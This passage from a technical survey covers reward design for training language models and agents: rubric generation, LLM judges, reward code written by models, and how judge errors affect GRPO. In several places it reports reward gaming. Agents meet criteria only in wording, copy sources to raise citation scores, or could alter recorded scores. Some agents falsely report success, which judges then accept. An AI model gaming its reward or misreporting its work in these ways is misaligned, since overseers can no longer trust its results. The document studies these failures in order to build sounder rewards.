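For the four weights in the bicarbonate example, $M_{\text{eff}}$ is about 3.5, so the typical error is a little over half that of a single mark. But the team acknowledges that errors shared across criteria don't average out. Such errors are likely because the team's judge returns all the marks for an answer in one reply. If the judge misreads the answer or gives credit for its confident tone, several marks can be wrong together.

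After training, the policy earned 71.7% of the available reward on questions it had not seen. It also beat the original Llama model on four mathematics and science tests unrelated to the documents. The main comparisons are with the original model and a version trained on examples, so they don't show how well the policy would have done if the same judge had read the same passage but given a single overall score. The policy answered in one turn, without tools.

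### Training the rubric writer and the judge

The rubric writers described so far follow a prompt and aren't updated when they write bad rubrics. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains both the writer and the judge. Its system, Rubric-ARM, uses two copies of Qwen3-8B and a dataset of reply pairs labeled to show which reply is better.

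Both copies first learn from examples of rubrics and judgments. The team then alternates between two phases. In the first, it holds the writer fixed and uses GRPO to train the judge, which is rewarded for choosing the labelled reply and for addressing every criterion. In the second, it holds the judge fixed and trains the writer, which is rewarded when its rubric leads the judge to the labelled reply. Training the writer first in each cycle lowered average accuracy from 74.8% to 72.4%, perhaps because an untrained judge gives the writer unreliable feedback.

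One prompt used to test Rubric-ARM describes armed conflict at length, then asks whether a thumb war is violent. One reply discusses real wars and the other discusses the game. Rubric-ARM's rubric-writing model made addressing thumb wars a hard rule, and its judge correctly chose the reply about the game. Another judge model chose the reply about real wars.

Across a set of such tests, Rubric-ARM scored 74.8%, compared with 70.1% for an earlier system whose writer and judge learned only from examples and 58.9% for an untrained Qwen3-8B doing both jobs. When Rubric-ARM supplies the reward for GRPO, the policy first writes an anchor reply, as in ArenaRL. The judge compares each sampled reply with the anchor in both orders, and the reply receives a reward of 0, 0.5 or 1. On tests of instruction-following and general quality, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 46.8 before training, 55.4 after training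 with Rubric-ARM and 52.3 after training with RM-R1, a judge that reasons at length before choosing. All of these tests use single replies.

The writer learns whatever criteria help the judge reproduce the labels. If the people or models that labelled the data preferred long replies, a criterion requiring thorough detail would earn as much reward as one that identified a real strength. Training on labels replaces the reference answers with another source of human or machine opinion that is harder to inspect.

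### Changing the question to suit the rubric

Some questions are too open-ended for a good rubric. For example, no list of criteria can cover every good answer to "Explain machine learning", so the rubric writer resorts to vague ones. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewrites the questions along with the rubrics.

They show how this can go wrong with a user's question about safe testosterone levels in men. A simple rewrite changed the question to one about the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline. The rubric then required an exact figure and an attribution to the guideline, and four sampled answers failed all six criteria. Because their scores were identical, the answers provided no training signal for GRPO.

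QUBRIC extracts key points from answers by four stronger models, then writes a new question with a scenario built around one or two of those points. In one example, the question put the reader in the role of a sports doctor whose patient, an Olympic powerlifter, had a testosterone level of 1,450 ng/dL. Two of the four answers included ruling out natural causes, and three included checking for outside sources of the hormone. Ten of the 13 criteria distinguished between the answers.

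In QUBRIC, a model writes the criteria by comparing a stronger model's answer with the policy's own and looking for what the policy left out. It tries to include in each criterion the knowledge a judge needs to apply it. For example, a judge can easily check whether an answer says that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding, but has to know the science if the criterion only asks for a scientifically accurate explanation. Judges agreed with one another more often on criteria that included the necessary knowledge, although the test had only 59 criteria that didn't. QUBRIC keeps only questions on which the untrained policy's pass rate is between 20% and 50%.

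The team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 8,000 such questions and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests.

| Training | ArenaHard, hard prompts |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.0 |
| Rubrics for the original questions | 68.6 |
| QUBRIC without the difficulty filter | 69.7 |
| QUBRIC without comparing answers | 71.1 |
| Full QUBRIC | 76.5 |

Rubrics for the original questions made the model slightly worse. Leaving out either the filter or the comparison also removed nearly all of the gain, so writing a rubric for every prompt does not guarantee a useful reward. With full QUBRIC, the model's score for following strict formatting instructions fell from 84.0 to 82.3.

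These results are for single answers, but the team also trained a shopping assistant and tested it on 200 multi-turn conversations. Its helpfulness score was 55.1 with checkable rewards alone, 58.7 with general criteria and 67.6 with criteria written for each request. The request-specific criteria led the assistant to repeat recommendations and invent product IDs, and adding the general criteria back largely stopped this. Both the test and its scoring are Amazon's own.

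Rewriting questions suits a developer who needs training tasks and can choose them freely. It is less useful if the agent must learn from a fixed set of real requests, because rewriting may remove the vagueness that makes those requests hard.

### Criteria that change during training

A fixed rubric can miss things that only appear once the agent starts working. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) revise the criteria while training an agent that answers research questions. The agent, based on Qwen3-8B, can search the web, open pages and look up scientific papers before it writes a report with citations. In the tests, it used up to ten tool calls per report.

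Before training, the software searches the web for each question, and GPT-4.1 uses the results to write a first set of criteria, which stay in use throughout. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads the group's reports together with the searches behind them and proposes new criteria. Some reward useful information that an attempt has discovered. Others penalise bad habits, such as copying source text word for word to improve the citation score. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, then gives each final report a mark $m_k$ of 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. The combined score is

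$$S=\frac{\sum_k w_k m_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0}w_k}$$

Penalties have negative weights and don't count toward the denominator. Suppose a rubric has two positive criteria with weights 2 and 1, and a penalty of −1 for copying. A report that meets both positive criteria but copies its sources gets 2/3, and one that copies and meets neither criterion gets −1/3.

To keep the list short, the software drops any added criterion on which all attempts get the same mark. Of the rest, it keeps those whose marks have the highest standard deviation. This selects criteria that can influence GRPO, but it favours those that split the group evenly, so a criterion about a rare but serious error could be dropped while one about a common matter of style is kept. Dropping a criterion that every attempt now meets also removes the reward for continuing to meet it, unless the original rubric covers the same point.

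DR Tulu averaged 53.9 on four research benchmarks after learning from demonstrations and 65.6 after reinforcement learning. In a separate comparison, removing the changing criteria lowered the average by up to 2 points, and the gap grew as training continued. So most of the improvement probably came from other parts of the training, including the fixed criteria.

The team also compared three fixed rewards over 500 steps, starting from an earlier model that averaged 54.7. Training with a general judging prompt raised the average only to 54.8, because losses on three benchmarks nearly cancelled a large gain on the fourth. Training with question-specific rubrics raised it to 55.6 when the rubrics were written without a search, and to 56.7 when they were written from search results. This order fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that specific, well-informed criteria work best, though the differences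 are small.

A strong commercial judge was not essential. With Qwen3-8B as both rubric writer and judge, the agent reached 58.3 after 1,000 steps, compared with 59.6 using the GPT models. The project still required a lot of compute, with the final run taking 27,000 GPU hours.

Although GPT-4.1 receives the searches when it writes criteria, the rubric scores only the final report. The team adds small rewards for formatting, searching and citing, but training still reinforces wasted searches in successful attempts. As with RULER, the average reward is a poor measure of progress because the standard changes during training. Shao and colleagues found that a higher training reward did not always mean better results on the benchmarks.

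### Who chooses the criteria, and who can check them

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, people chose the sources of the reference answers, told the rubric-writing model what to look for and set the numerical weight of each label. The model chose the criteria and assigned their labels. The weights seem to have mattered less than the criteria. The HealthBench score was 37.2% with the full rubric, 38.8% without the labels and 34.9% with only the Essential criteria. A developer reviewing a generated rubric should probably look for missing or mistaken criteria before adjusting the weights.

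Such mistakes are easy to find on inspection. One published science question is about the solubility of boric acid and how "immulcifiers", presumably a garbled form of "emulsifiers", could affect it. The model that wrote the rubric copied the word into an Important criterion, so an answer that points out that no such substances exist could lose credit. The reference answer is a single sentence about boric acid, so the model also had to supply most of the other criteria from its own knowledge.

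The bicarbonate rubric has a different flaw. Its Pitfall item has a weight of −1 and describes the mistake itself, which is failing to mention the risk of correcting too fast. Explicit aggregation assumes that Pitfall items describe avoiding a mistake and gives them a weight of +0.9, so applying it literally to this item would reward responses that omit the risk.

A developer could not identify either problem from a score of 0.6 alone. With a rubric and separate marks, the developer can find the criterion that lowered an attempt's reward, correct it, and have the judge re-mark the saved attempts on that criterion. Implicit aggregation, which gave the better results, keeps the readable criteria but not the separate marks.

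Nobody will read every criterion, however. The medical dataset alone has about 155,000, which would take one person more than 2,500 hours at a minute each. The marks can help reviewers choose which criteria to read. A criterion that every attempt fails may contain an invented fact, as in the testosterone example. If every attempt suddenly starts to pass a criterion, the agent may have learned to satisfy it in wording only.

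## Reward code written by language models

A language model can write a scoring program before training starts. Like a hand-written reward function, the program then scores attempts without calling a model, whereas a generated rubric still needs a judge to read every attempt. For the inbox assistant, the program might give 1 point if the answer contains the landing time from the reference answer and subtract a small amount for each search.

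Language models can easily write a reward program that runs, but it is hard to know what an agent will learn from it. The robotics researchers who developed this approach trained a simulated robot with each program to find out.

### Rewards for simulated robots

A robot that is rewarded only for finishing a task may never finish it by chance. Developers therefore write dense rewards, which give credit throughout an attempt for signs of progress, such as moving the hand closer to an object. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao et al., 2023) uses GPT-4 to write the code for these rewards from a one-sentence goal and a short description of the simulator. After training, a person watches a video of the robot and describes what went wrong in ordinary language, and GPT-4 revises the code. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the generated rewards worked about as well as expert-written ones, or better.

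Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, replaced the person with a fitness function $F$, a program that measures how well a trained policy does the task. GPT-4 reads the simulator's source code and writes 16 reward functions. The software trains a policy on each and measures its fitness. GPT-4 then gets the best program, its fitness score and a record of how each term in the reward changed during training, and writes 16 revised versions. After five rounds, the program with the highest fitness wins. The search is looking for

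$$R^*=\arg\max_R F(\mathcal{A}(R))$$

where $\mathcal{A}(R)$ is the policy that training produces with reward $R$.

Two rounds of 16 programs, with revisions between them, gave better results than 32 programs written at once. Eureka reports that its rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks, but this figure seems to include ties. In the detailed results, its rewards matched or beat the experts' on all nine tasks in one collection and 15 of 20 in the other, for a total of 24 of 29 (83%).

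Eureka ran five separate searches per task, or 400 training runs. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) reports that one run takes hours on control tasks like these, and a full search takes hundreds of hours. Much of that work is wasted. In tree searches on seven tasks, 77% of the 684 candidates neither improved on the best program so far nor appeared in a later prompt. Li and colleagues let an agent consult the full record of past programs, scores and errors before it writes new programs. With the same number of training runs, its average success rate on ten two-handed manipulation tasks was 29.9% higher than the average for earlier methods.

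### The same loop with GRPO

Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, applied this kind of search to grade-school mathematics. They started with three hand-written rewards. Two check the format, and the third gives 3 points for the right answer, −1.5 for a clearly wrong answer and −2.5 for no answer.

In each of five rounds, the language model Kimi K2 received 20 example problems and a ranked list of earlier candidate reward functions, then wrote ten new ones. The software checked that each candidate ran safely, then trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 500 GRPO steps on the sum of that candidate and the three starting rewards. After the search, the team tried combinations of candidates. Each row below adds candidates to the starting rewards.

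| Added candidates | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.609 | 43.8% |
| Best single candidate | 0.787 | 64.9% |
| Top three | 0.738 | 58.5% |
| Top five | 0.789 | 65.1% |
| One from each round | 0.795 | 66.0% |
| Five at random | 0.047 | 2.4% |

The team ranked candidates by F1, which combines precision (the share of readable answers that are right) with a recall that counts unreadable answers as misses. Every answer is right, wrong or unreadable, so with accuracy $a$ this works out as

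$$F_1=\frac{2a}{1+a}$$

F1 therefore ranks the candidates exactly as accuracy does, and only makes the scores look higher.

The 50 screening runs took 25,000 training steps and about 40 hours on one consumer graphics card. Testing seven combinations added another 3,300 steps. Three training runs with the best combination gave accuracies of 62.7%, 65.2% and 66.0%, so its lead over the top five is within the normal variation between runs.

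The gain over the starting rewards is much larger than that variation, but some of it may come from formatting. An answer counts only if it appears between the requested tags. When the team also accepted numbers elsewhere in the output, accuracy for the top-three combination rose from 58.5% to 67.7%, slightly above the best combination's 67.3%. They don't report accuracy under this looser rule for the starting rewards, so it is unclear how much of the 22-point gain reflects better mathematics.

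It is also unclear how much the ranked list helped Kimi K2 write better rewards. The candidates' average F1 rose from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the last, but a single very bad candidate can lower a round's average by more than that. Ahmadi and colleagues argue that the feedback helped because five random candidates did badly together. But one of those five had scored 0.059 by itself, so the result mainly shows that one harmful reward can ruin a combination. A fairer test would compare the search with 50 candidates written without feedback.

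### What the winning and losing programs did

The best single candidate reward counts the non-empty lines in the model's reasoning and doesn't check the answer. It gives 3 points for three or more lines, 2 for two, 1 for one and −1 for none. Once every attempt in a group has at least three lines, they all get the same 3 points, which cancel when GRPO computes advantages. The trained model averaged about six lines, so by the end of training this reward probably had little effect on most groups.

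One of the worst candidate reward functions was meant to stop the model from copying the answer into its reasoning. It gave −1 if the correct number appeared there and 1 otherwise. After training with it, the model got only 5.5% of problems right, even though the total reward still favoured correct answers. Excluding the format rewards, a correct attempt with the number in its reasoning earned 2 points, while a clearly wrong attempt without it earned −0.5.

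The problem arises when every attempt in a group is right or every attempt is wrong. The new term can then be the only thing that makes their scores differ, so GRPO trained the model to keep the correct number out of its reasoning, and the model had to guess at the end. A developer could check individual scores, see that right answers score higher than wrong ones, and still miss this problem.

All of this concerns mathematics problems with known answers, which the model solves in one reply without tools. An agent's reward would also have to account for long trajectories, tool results and changes to the environment.

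### Combining hand-written checks for agents

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, come closer to that case with agents in two text-based worlds, the household ALFWorld and the laboratory ScienceWorld. Their system, DERL, doesn't write free-form code. A small language model combines four hand-written scores into a formula. One score, $g_1$, records whether the task succeeded. The others, $g_2$, $g_3$ and $g_4$, are the average scores that simple rules give to the steps in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. One possible formula is

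$$g_1+\frac{g_2g_3}{2}-\frac{g_4}{3}$$

A successful attempt with step averages of 0.5, 1 and 0 would get 1.25.

DERL uses GRPO to train an agent with each formula, then measures the agent's success rate on separate validation tasks. That rate becomes the formula's reward, and GRPO updates the model that writes the formulas. The table shows success rates for the final agents, averaged over four runs. RLVMR is an earlier method with a hand-designed reward for the agent's steps.

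| Reward | ALFWorld, familiar task types | ALFWorld, new task types | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 71.1% | 29.7% | 13.7% | 10.9% |
| Average of the four scores | 85.4% | 30.5% | 31.3% | 18.0% |
| RLVMR | 87.9% | 56.3% | 34.4% | 26.5% |
| DERL, one formula | 89.1% | 65.0% | 43.0% | 30.1% |
| DERL, a new formula each round | 88.3% | 76.4% | 95.3% | 31.3% |

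In ALFWorld, averaging the four scores helped on familiar tasks but hardly at all on new ones, so the choice of formula matters. With one formula, DERL also beat RLVMR in every column, though the RLVMR results come from an earlier paper, not a new run. People still wrote the checks, including the rules for scoring steps. DERL automated combining them, a task that in ART·E meant balancing about eight extra terms by hand.

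### A comparison with an expert's reward

Sony AI's racing agent GT Sophy plays Gran Turismo better than top human players. Reinforcement-learning experts and game designers refined its reward over time. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) tried to match it from the single instruction "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".

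In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions and the software trained agents on five of them. GPT-4.1 used race data and video to compare every pair of agents and picked the best one. A researcher then watched that agent and wrote feedback for the next round. In a second version, a language model wrote the feedback. In a third, GPT-4o wrote only one reward function per round and a person gave feedback. The team ran each version ten times.

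| Version | Agents within the limits | Agents that placed better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Several rewards, human feedback | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward, human feedback | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Several rewards, model feedback | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The limits cover time spent touching other cars and time spent off the track. The team set each at the highest value among five GT Sophy agents, so GT Sophy passes by definition. Without human feedback, seven of the ten final agents broke a limit. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between ten agents within the limits and three, but it could easily explain the difference between three wins over GT Sophy and one.

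These searches needed a lot of computing time. Training GT Sophy takes about ten days on one data-centre GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Each trial run was a fifth as long, so the 20 trial runs in one search would take about 40 days on the same equipment, and the final run would take another ten.

### The score that chooses the program

Every search needs a way to decide which program produced the best agent. Eureka's benchmarks supplied a fitness function, and the mathematics problems came with answers. For a new task, the developer still has to define success by providing such a measure, even when a language model writes the reward code. Ma and colleagues point out that for racing, this isn't necessarily easier than writing the reward. The developer of an inbox assistant would need test questions with reference answers, or people to grade the agent's replies.

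A developer who already has a trusted score could train on it directly, but a pass-or-fail score may give GRPO nothing to learn from when every attempt fails, and careful human assessment may be too slow to use during training. Using the score only to search for a reward function requires far fewer assessments, since testing 50 trained agents on 100 questions each takes 5,000 graded answers, while 500 steps of ART·E's training take 24,000. The trusted score can therefore take more time or money per answer than a training reward.

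An agent can still behave badly in ways that score doesn't measure. If the score counts only correct answers, the search will rank two equally accurate inbox assistants equally, even if one quotes private messages unnecessarily. In one *Eureka* experiment, Ma and colleagues used human comments instead of the fitness function to teach a simulated humanoid to run. It ran a little slower than the version with the highest fitness, but most of the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred it.

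A judge can choose the program when no such measure exists. In the Gran Turismo study, GPT-4.1 given both video and numerical race data agreed with human preferences 74% of the time, close to the 79% agreement among people. With video alone, its agreement fell to 63%. *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also replaces human feedback with a model that reviews videos of the robot. It reports an average success rate of 93.7% on four manipulation tasks, better than with expert-designed rewards. But in this system one model writes both the reward code and the conditions for success, so it could misread the task in the same way in both.

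Choosing the best of many candidates also favours lucky ones. If 50 agents each have a true accuracy of 65% and their measurement errors are independent, the best score on 100 questions will be about 11 points too high on average. On the 1,319 questions in the mathematics test, it will be about 3 points too high. Ahmadi and colleagues used that test both to choose rewards and to report the final results, so their gain may be slightly inflated, but by far less than 22 points. Cheng and colleagues avoid this bias by choosing formulas on validation tasks and reporting results on separate test tasks.

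The scorer also needs protection if an agent writes the code. Li and colleagues give their agent tools for reading and editing files, but they run the scorer outside the agent's environment and don't let the agent change the recorded scores. Otherwise, the agent could raise a program's score without improving the program.

### Limiting what generated code can change

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, limit the harm that bad reward code can do to a robot. Their model writes a function $\Phi(s)$ that estimates progress in state $s$. Each step then earns

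$$\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

plus a bonus when the task succeeds, where $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. This form is called potential-based shaping. In theory, it can make learning faster or slower but can't change which policy is best, so a separate success condition still defines the goal.

The guarantee is less useful for standard GRPO, which adds up all the rewards in an attempt. With $\gamma=1$, the progress terms add up to $\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the first state and $s_T$ the last. Every attempt in a group starts from the same state, so $\Phi(s_0)$ cancels. For tasks that end, the guarantee generally requires $\Phi(s_T)$ to be zero, so the progress terms have no effect on the advantages. Keeping $\Phi(s_T)$ as partial credit gives GRPO a training signal, but the guarantee no longer holds. A version of GRPO that rewards individual steps could still benefit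 from the shaping.

### Code or a judge

OpenPipe spent about $80 on GPU time for one ART·E run, so a search that tests 50 reward programs with full runs of that size would cost about $4,000. Under the assumptions used earlier for RULER, a judge would add about $79 to a single run, so the search would become cheaper than the judge only after about 50 runs. Shorter trial runs would lower that number. Asking a model for one reward function and reviewing it by hand costs almost nothing, but doesn't test how the function affects training.

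The finished code is as repeatable as a hand-written function and more repeatable than a judge, but the search that produces it is less repeatable. A second search may produce different programs, and chance variation between training runs can change which program is selected.

Reward code is also easier to inspect than a judge's decision, but a reviewer can't judge its quality by how closely it resembles an expert's code. Eureka's rewards mostly correlated weakly with the human-written ones they beat, and in Gran Turismo, similarity to GT Sophy's reward was not strongly related to racing performance. Reading the code can reveal a missing condition, but it may not show how the reward will affect training. The reward that penalised showing the answer did exactly what its author intended and still ruined training.

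The biggest difference is in what the reward code can measure. A simulator provides exact positions and speeds, but an inbox assistant mostly produces text. Code can count the assistant's searches or look for a known landing time in its answer. Without calling a language model, however, code cannot reliably check whether a free-form answer explains a flight change clearly.

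## Judge errors and how much of them GRPO tolerates

A judge can assess answers that code can't, but it sometimes rewards a failed attempt or rejects a good one. Several teams have compared judges with human experts to measure how often this happens. Others have deliberately corrupted rewards to see how much error GRPO tolerates before the model stops learning.

### Judges and rules compared with experts

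*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison for multi-step agents. It contains 1,302 attempts at web tasks, such as finding a product in an online shop or updating a schedule at work. Six people who research web agents reviewed each attempt's screenshots, actions and reasoning and marked it a success or a failure. Where two of them labelled the same attempts, they agreed 89.3% of the time.

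The team then ran 12 judges and the web benchmarks' usual rule-based checks on the attempts, and compared the verdicts with the experts'. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that succeeded, and recall is the share of successful attempts that were accepted. The judges below read the agent's reasoning and a text version of the final web page.

| Scorer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | 83.8% | 55.9% |
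| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.5% | 86.1% |

None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the attempts each one accepted were failures. The rules made the opposite error, rejecting nearly half of the successful attempts. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and failed an agent that gave the same name in a full sentence.

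Many of the judges' mistakes came from accepting the agent's account of what had happened. One agent tried several times to apply a search filter and failed, then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the attempt. Another agent was supposed to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the cart, and the judge described this as a purchase. Showing the judge more of the page didn't reliably help. GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% with a screenshot of the final page and 62.1% with the screenshot and the page's text.

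The judges were much worse at spotting side effects, such as buying something the user hadn't asked for. When GPT-4o mini reported one, it was right only about 7% of the time. A developer who subtracted points for every reported side effect would mostly punish harmless attempts.

These judges are models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model independently labelled 150 recorded attempts and disagreed on 74. Their task was harder than giving a pass-or-fail verdict, since they also had to decide whether the agent, the checker or the task itself caused a recorded failure.

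### High agreement can mean very little

*ParaAgent* (2026) tests a judge that supplied part of its training reward. On 100 trajectories, the judge agreed with human labels 89% of the time on quality, 83% on faithfulness and 81% on usefulness. These rates alone don't show that the judge is useful for training. If 83% of the answers were faithful, a judge that passed every answer would also be right about faithfulness 83% of the time, yet it would give GRPO no training signal.

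In *AgentLTL* (2026), a program and a judge both checked 1,917 attempts to see whether the tool results supported the answer. They agreed 77.6% of the time, but the program accepted only 20.9% of the answers and the judge only 6.4%. Two scorers that accepted answers at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.09.

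AgentLTL interprets the judge as the stricter scorer, treating the program's approval as necessary but not sufficient. The published rates don't fit this interpretation. They imply that only about 2.5% of the answers passed both scorers, so the program rejected most of the answers that the judge accepted. There are no expert labels to show which scorer was right.

Agreement can be much higher when the judge answers a narrow question. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), GPT-4.1 used grading notes to check individual subgoals, such as whether the agent had completed one part of a flight booking, and its kappa with a human was between 0.84 and 0.92. The result for one set of agents is based on only 73 subgoals from 20 conversations, but the high agreement fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that rubrics helped weak judges most.

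Giving judges a reference solution also helps most of them. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had six judges score sequences of tool calls for choice of tools, arguments, order and completeness, then compared the scores with those of a program that had the correct sequence. On hard requests, all six judges scored between 77% and 82% on the team's measure of alignment without the reference, regardless of their size. With the reference, most did better, but GPT-5.4 lost 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 3.9.

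The alignment measure gives partial credit for near misses. A judge that gave every sequence full marks would get an alignment equal to the sequences' average score, so 80% may be much less impressive than it sounds. Even with the reference, the judges agreed only moderately with one another (kappa of about 0.42). Asking them to reason before scoring raised alignment by at most 0.3 points.

### Order and repeated scoring

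All these judges scored one attempt at a time, so the results don't measure how strongly a judge like RULER's favours the first attempt in a list. Position bias is well documented for judges that compare chat replies, as Verma and colleagues note, but its size for long trajectories in groups of four or eight remains uncertain.

ArenaRL found that judges can also change their scores when they reread the same attempt. Verma and colleagues found that changing the judge's temperature, which controls how random its output is, moved average alignment by no more than 0.25 points. But individual verdicts can change while the average stays the same, and GRPO learns from the individual verdicts.

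*AgentLTL* deals with this by asking the judge five times and taking the majority verdict. If each verdict were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time. In practice the errors overlap. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that nine leading judges together provided only about as much information as two independent ones. Five calls to the same judge probably add even less information.

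### What the error rates do to the reward

Suppose a judge either passes an attempt, for a reward of 1, or fails it, for a reward of 0. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability that it passes a successful attempt, which is the same as recall. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it passes a failed one. The difference between them is called Youden's index:

$$J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$$

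A perfect judge has a $J$ of 1, and one that decides by coin toss has a $J$ of 0. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=p\,\text{TPR}+(1-p)\,\text{FPR}=\text{FPR}+J\,p$$

As long as the two rates stay fixed and $J$ is positive, the policy can raise its average reward only by succeeding more often. GRPO removes the constant FPR when it subtracts the group's mean reward.

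Take a judge with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1, so that $J$ is 0.7.

| True success rate | Right and rewarded | Wrong and rewarded | Share of rewarded attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 5% | 11% |
| 25% | 20% | 7.5% | 27% |
| 5% | 4% | 9.5% | 70% |

The judge is equally good in every row, but on the hardest tasks most of the attempts it rewards are failures. GRPO can still learn from these rewards because a correct attempt is eight times as likely to earn one as a wrong attempt. In groups of eight, the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong attempts is 69% of what a perfect check would give when the success rate is 25%, and 63% when it is 5%.

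The judge's errors make the updates much noisier. With a perfect check, a group of eight failures leaves the policy unchanged. This judge rewards at least one failure in 57% of such groups. If it rewards exactly one, that failure gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a lone success would get.

Lù and colleagues argue that judges need higher precision before they are useful for reinforcement learning. But as the table shows, precision changes with how often the agent succeeds, so $J$ is a better description of the judge itself. Their published success rates and precision are enough to calculate $J$ for GPT-4o and for the rules on three benchmarks: WebArena (copies of ordinary websites), VisualWebArena (which adds tasks that depend on images), and WorkArena++ (longer office tasks).

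| Benchmark | Scorer | TPR | FPR | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| WebArena | Rules | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| VisualWebArena | Rules | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| WorkArena++ | GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| WorkArena++ | Rules | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

The judge has a higher $J$ than the hand-written rules on all three benchmarks, despite its lower precision, so it would give GRPO a stronger signal if its errors were random. But it also passes 2.5 to 5 times as many failures as the rules do, which is a serious drawback if the agent can learn which failures pass.

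The result is the opposite in mathematics because a program can usually recognise a correct number. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates on MATH-500 that correspond to a $J$ of about 0.90 for a rule-based checker and 0.50 for a language model.

### Training on rewards with deliberate errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested whether $J$ predicts the outcome of training. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, checked its answers with unit tests, and flipped some of the verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, with groups of eight and no drift penalty. They then tested the models on 594 other problems, using the correct verdicts. The untrained model solved 12.8% of these.

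| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $J$ | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The false-negative rate is the share of right answers that the check rejects, or 1 minus the TPR. The results follow $J$ closely. A check that misses 70% of the right answers still improves the model, but one whose acceptance rate is only ten percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones almost wipes out the model's ability.

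The title refers to the team's theory that errors change the rate of learning but not its fate. They argue that as long as $J$ is above zero, the policy should eventually get as good as it would with perfect rewards, in roughly $1/J$ times as many steps. The experiment is consistent with this but can't confirm it, because the models trained on noisy rewards were still behind when training stopped.

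False positives harmed training more than false negatives at the same $J$. Rad and colleagues say this supports their theory, but the theory predicts that the run with only false positives would learn faster late in training, and that run did worse. Dividing by the group's standard deviation may explain the result better. For a task with a 13% success rate and groups of eight, the average advantage gap between right and wrong answers is 0.75 with only false negatives and 0.60 with only false positives.

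### Errors that hit one attempt or the whole group

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied which verdicts went wrong together. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each and measured the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems. In one version of the experiment, an error reversed every test result for a whole group of attempts, and in another it reversed every result for a single attempt.

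Reversing whole groups did surprisingly little harm at rates up to 30%, but performance dropped sharply at 40%. Without errors, the model averaged 0.890 late in training. It stayed within a point of that with up to 20% of groups reversed, and lost about two points with 30%. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the real loss could be larger than the measured one.

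When an error reverses every reward in a group, it also reverses every advantage. If this happens with probability $\epsilon$, the average advantage is

$$(1-\epsilon)\hat{A}-\epsilon\hat{A}=(1-2\epsilon)\hat{A}$$

At a 20% error rate, the average update is 60% as strong as it would be without errors and points in the same direction. Scoring a single attempt wrongly also changes the group's mean and standard deviation, and therefore the advantages of attempts that the check scored correctly.

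At a 10% error rate, Qwen3-8B finished at 0.883 when errors hit whole groups and 0.863 when they hit single attempts, compared with 0.884 without errors. In the same study, GLM4 9B finished at 0.895 with whole-group errors, 0.835 with single-attempt errors and 0.884 without errors. The single-attempt results are more relevant here because a judge is more likely to misread one attempt than to reverse the ranking of a whole group, but most of them come from only one or two runs.

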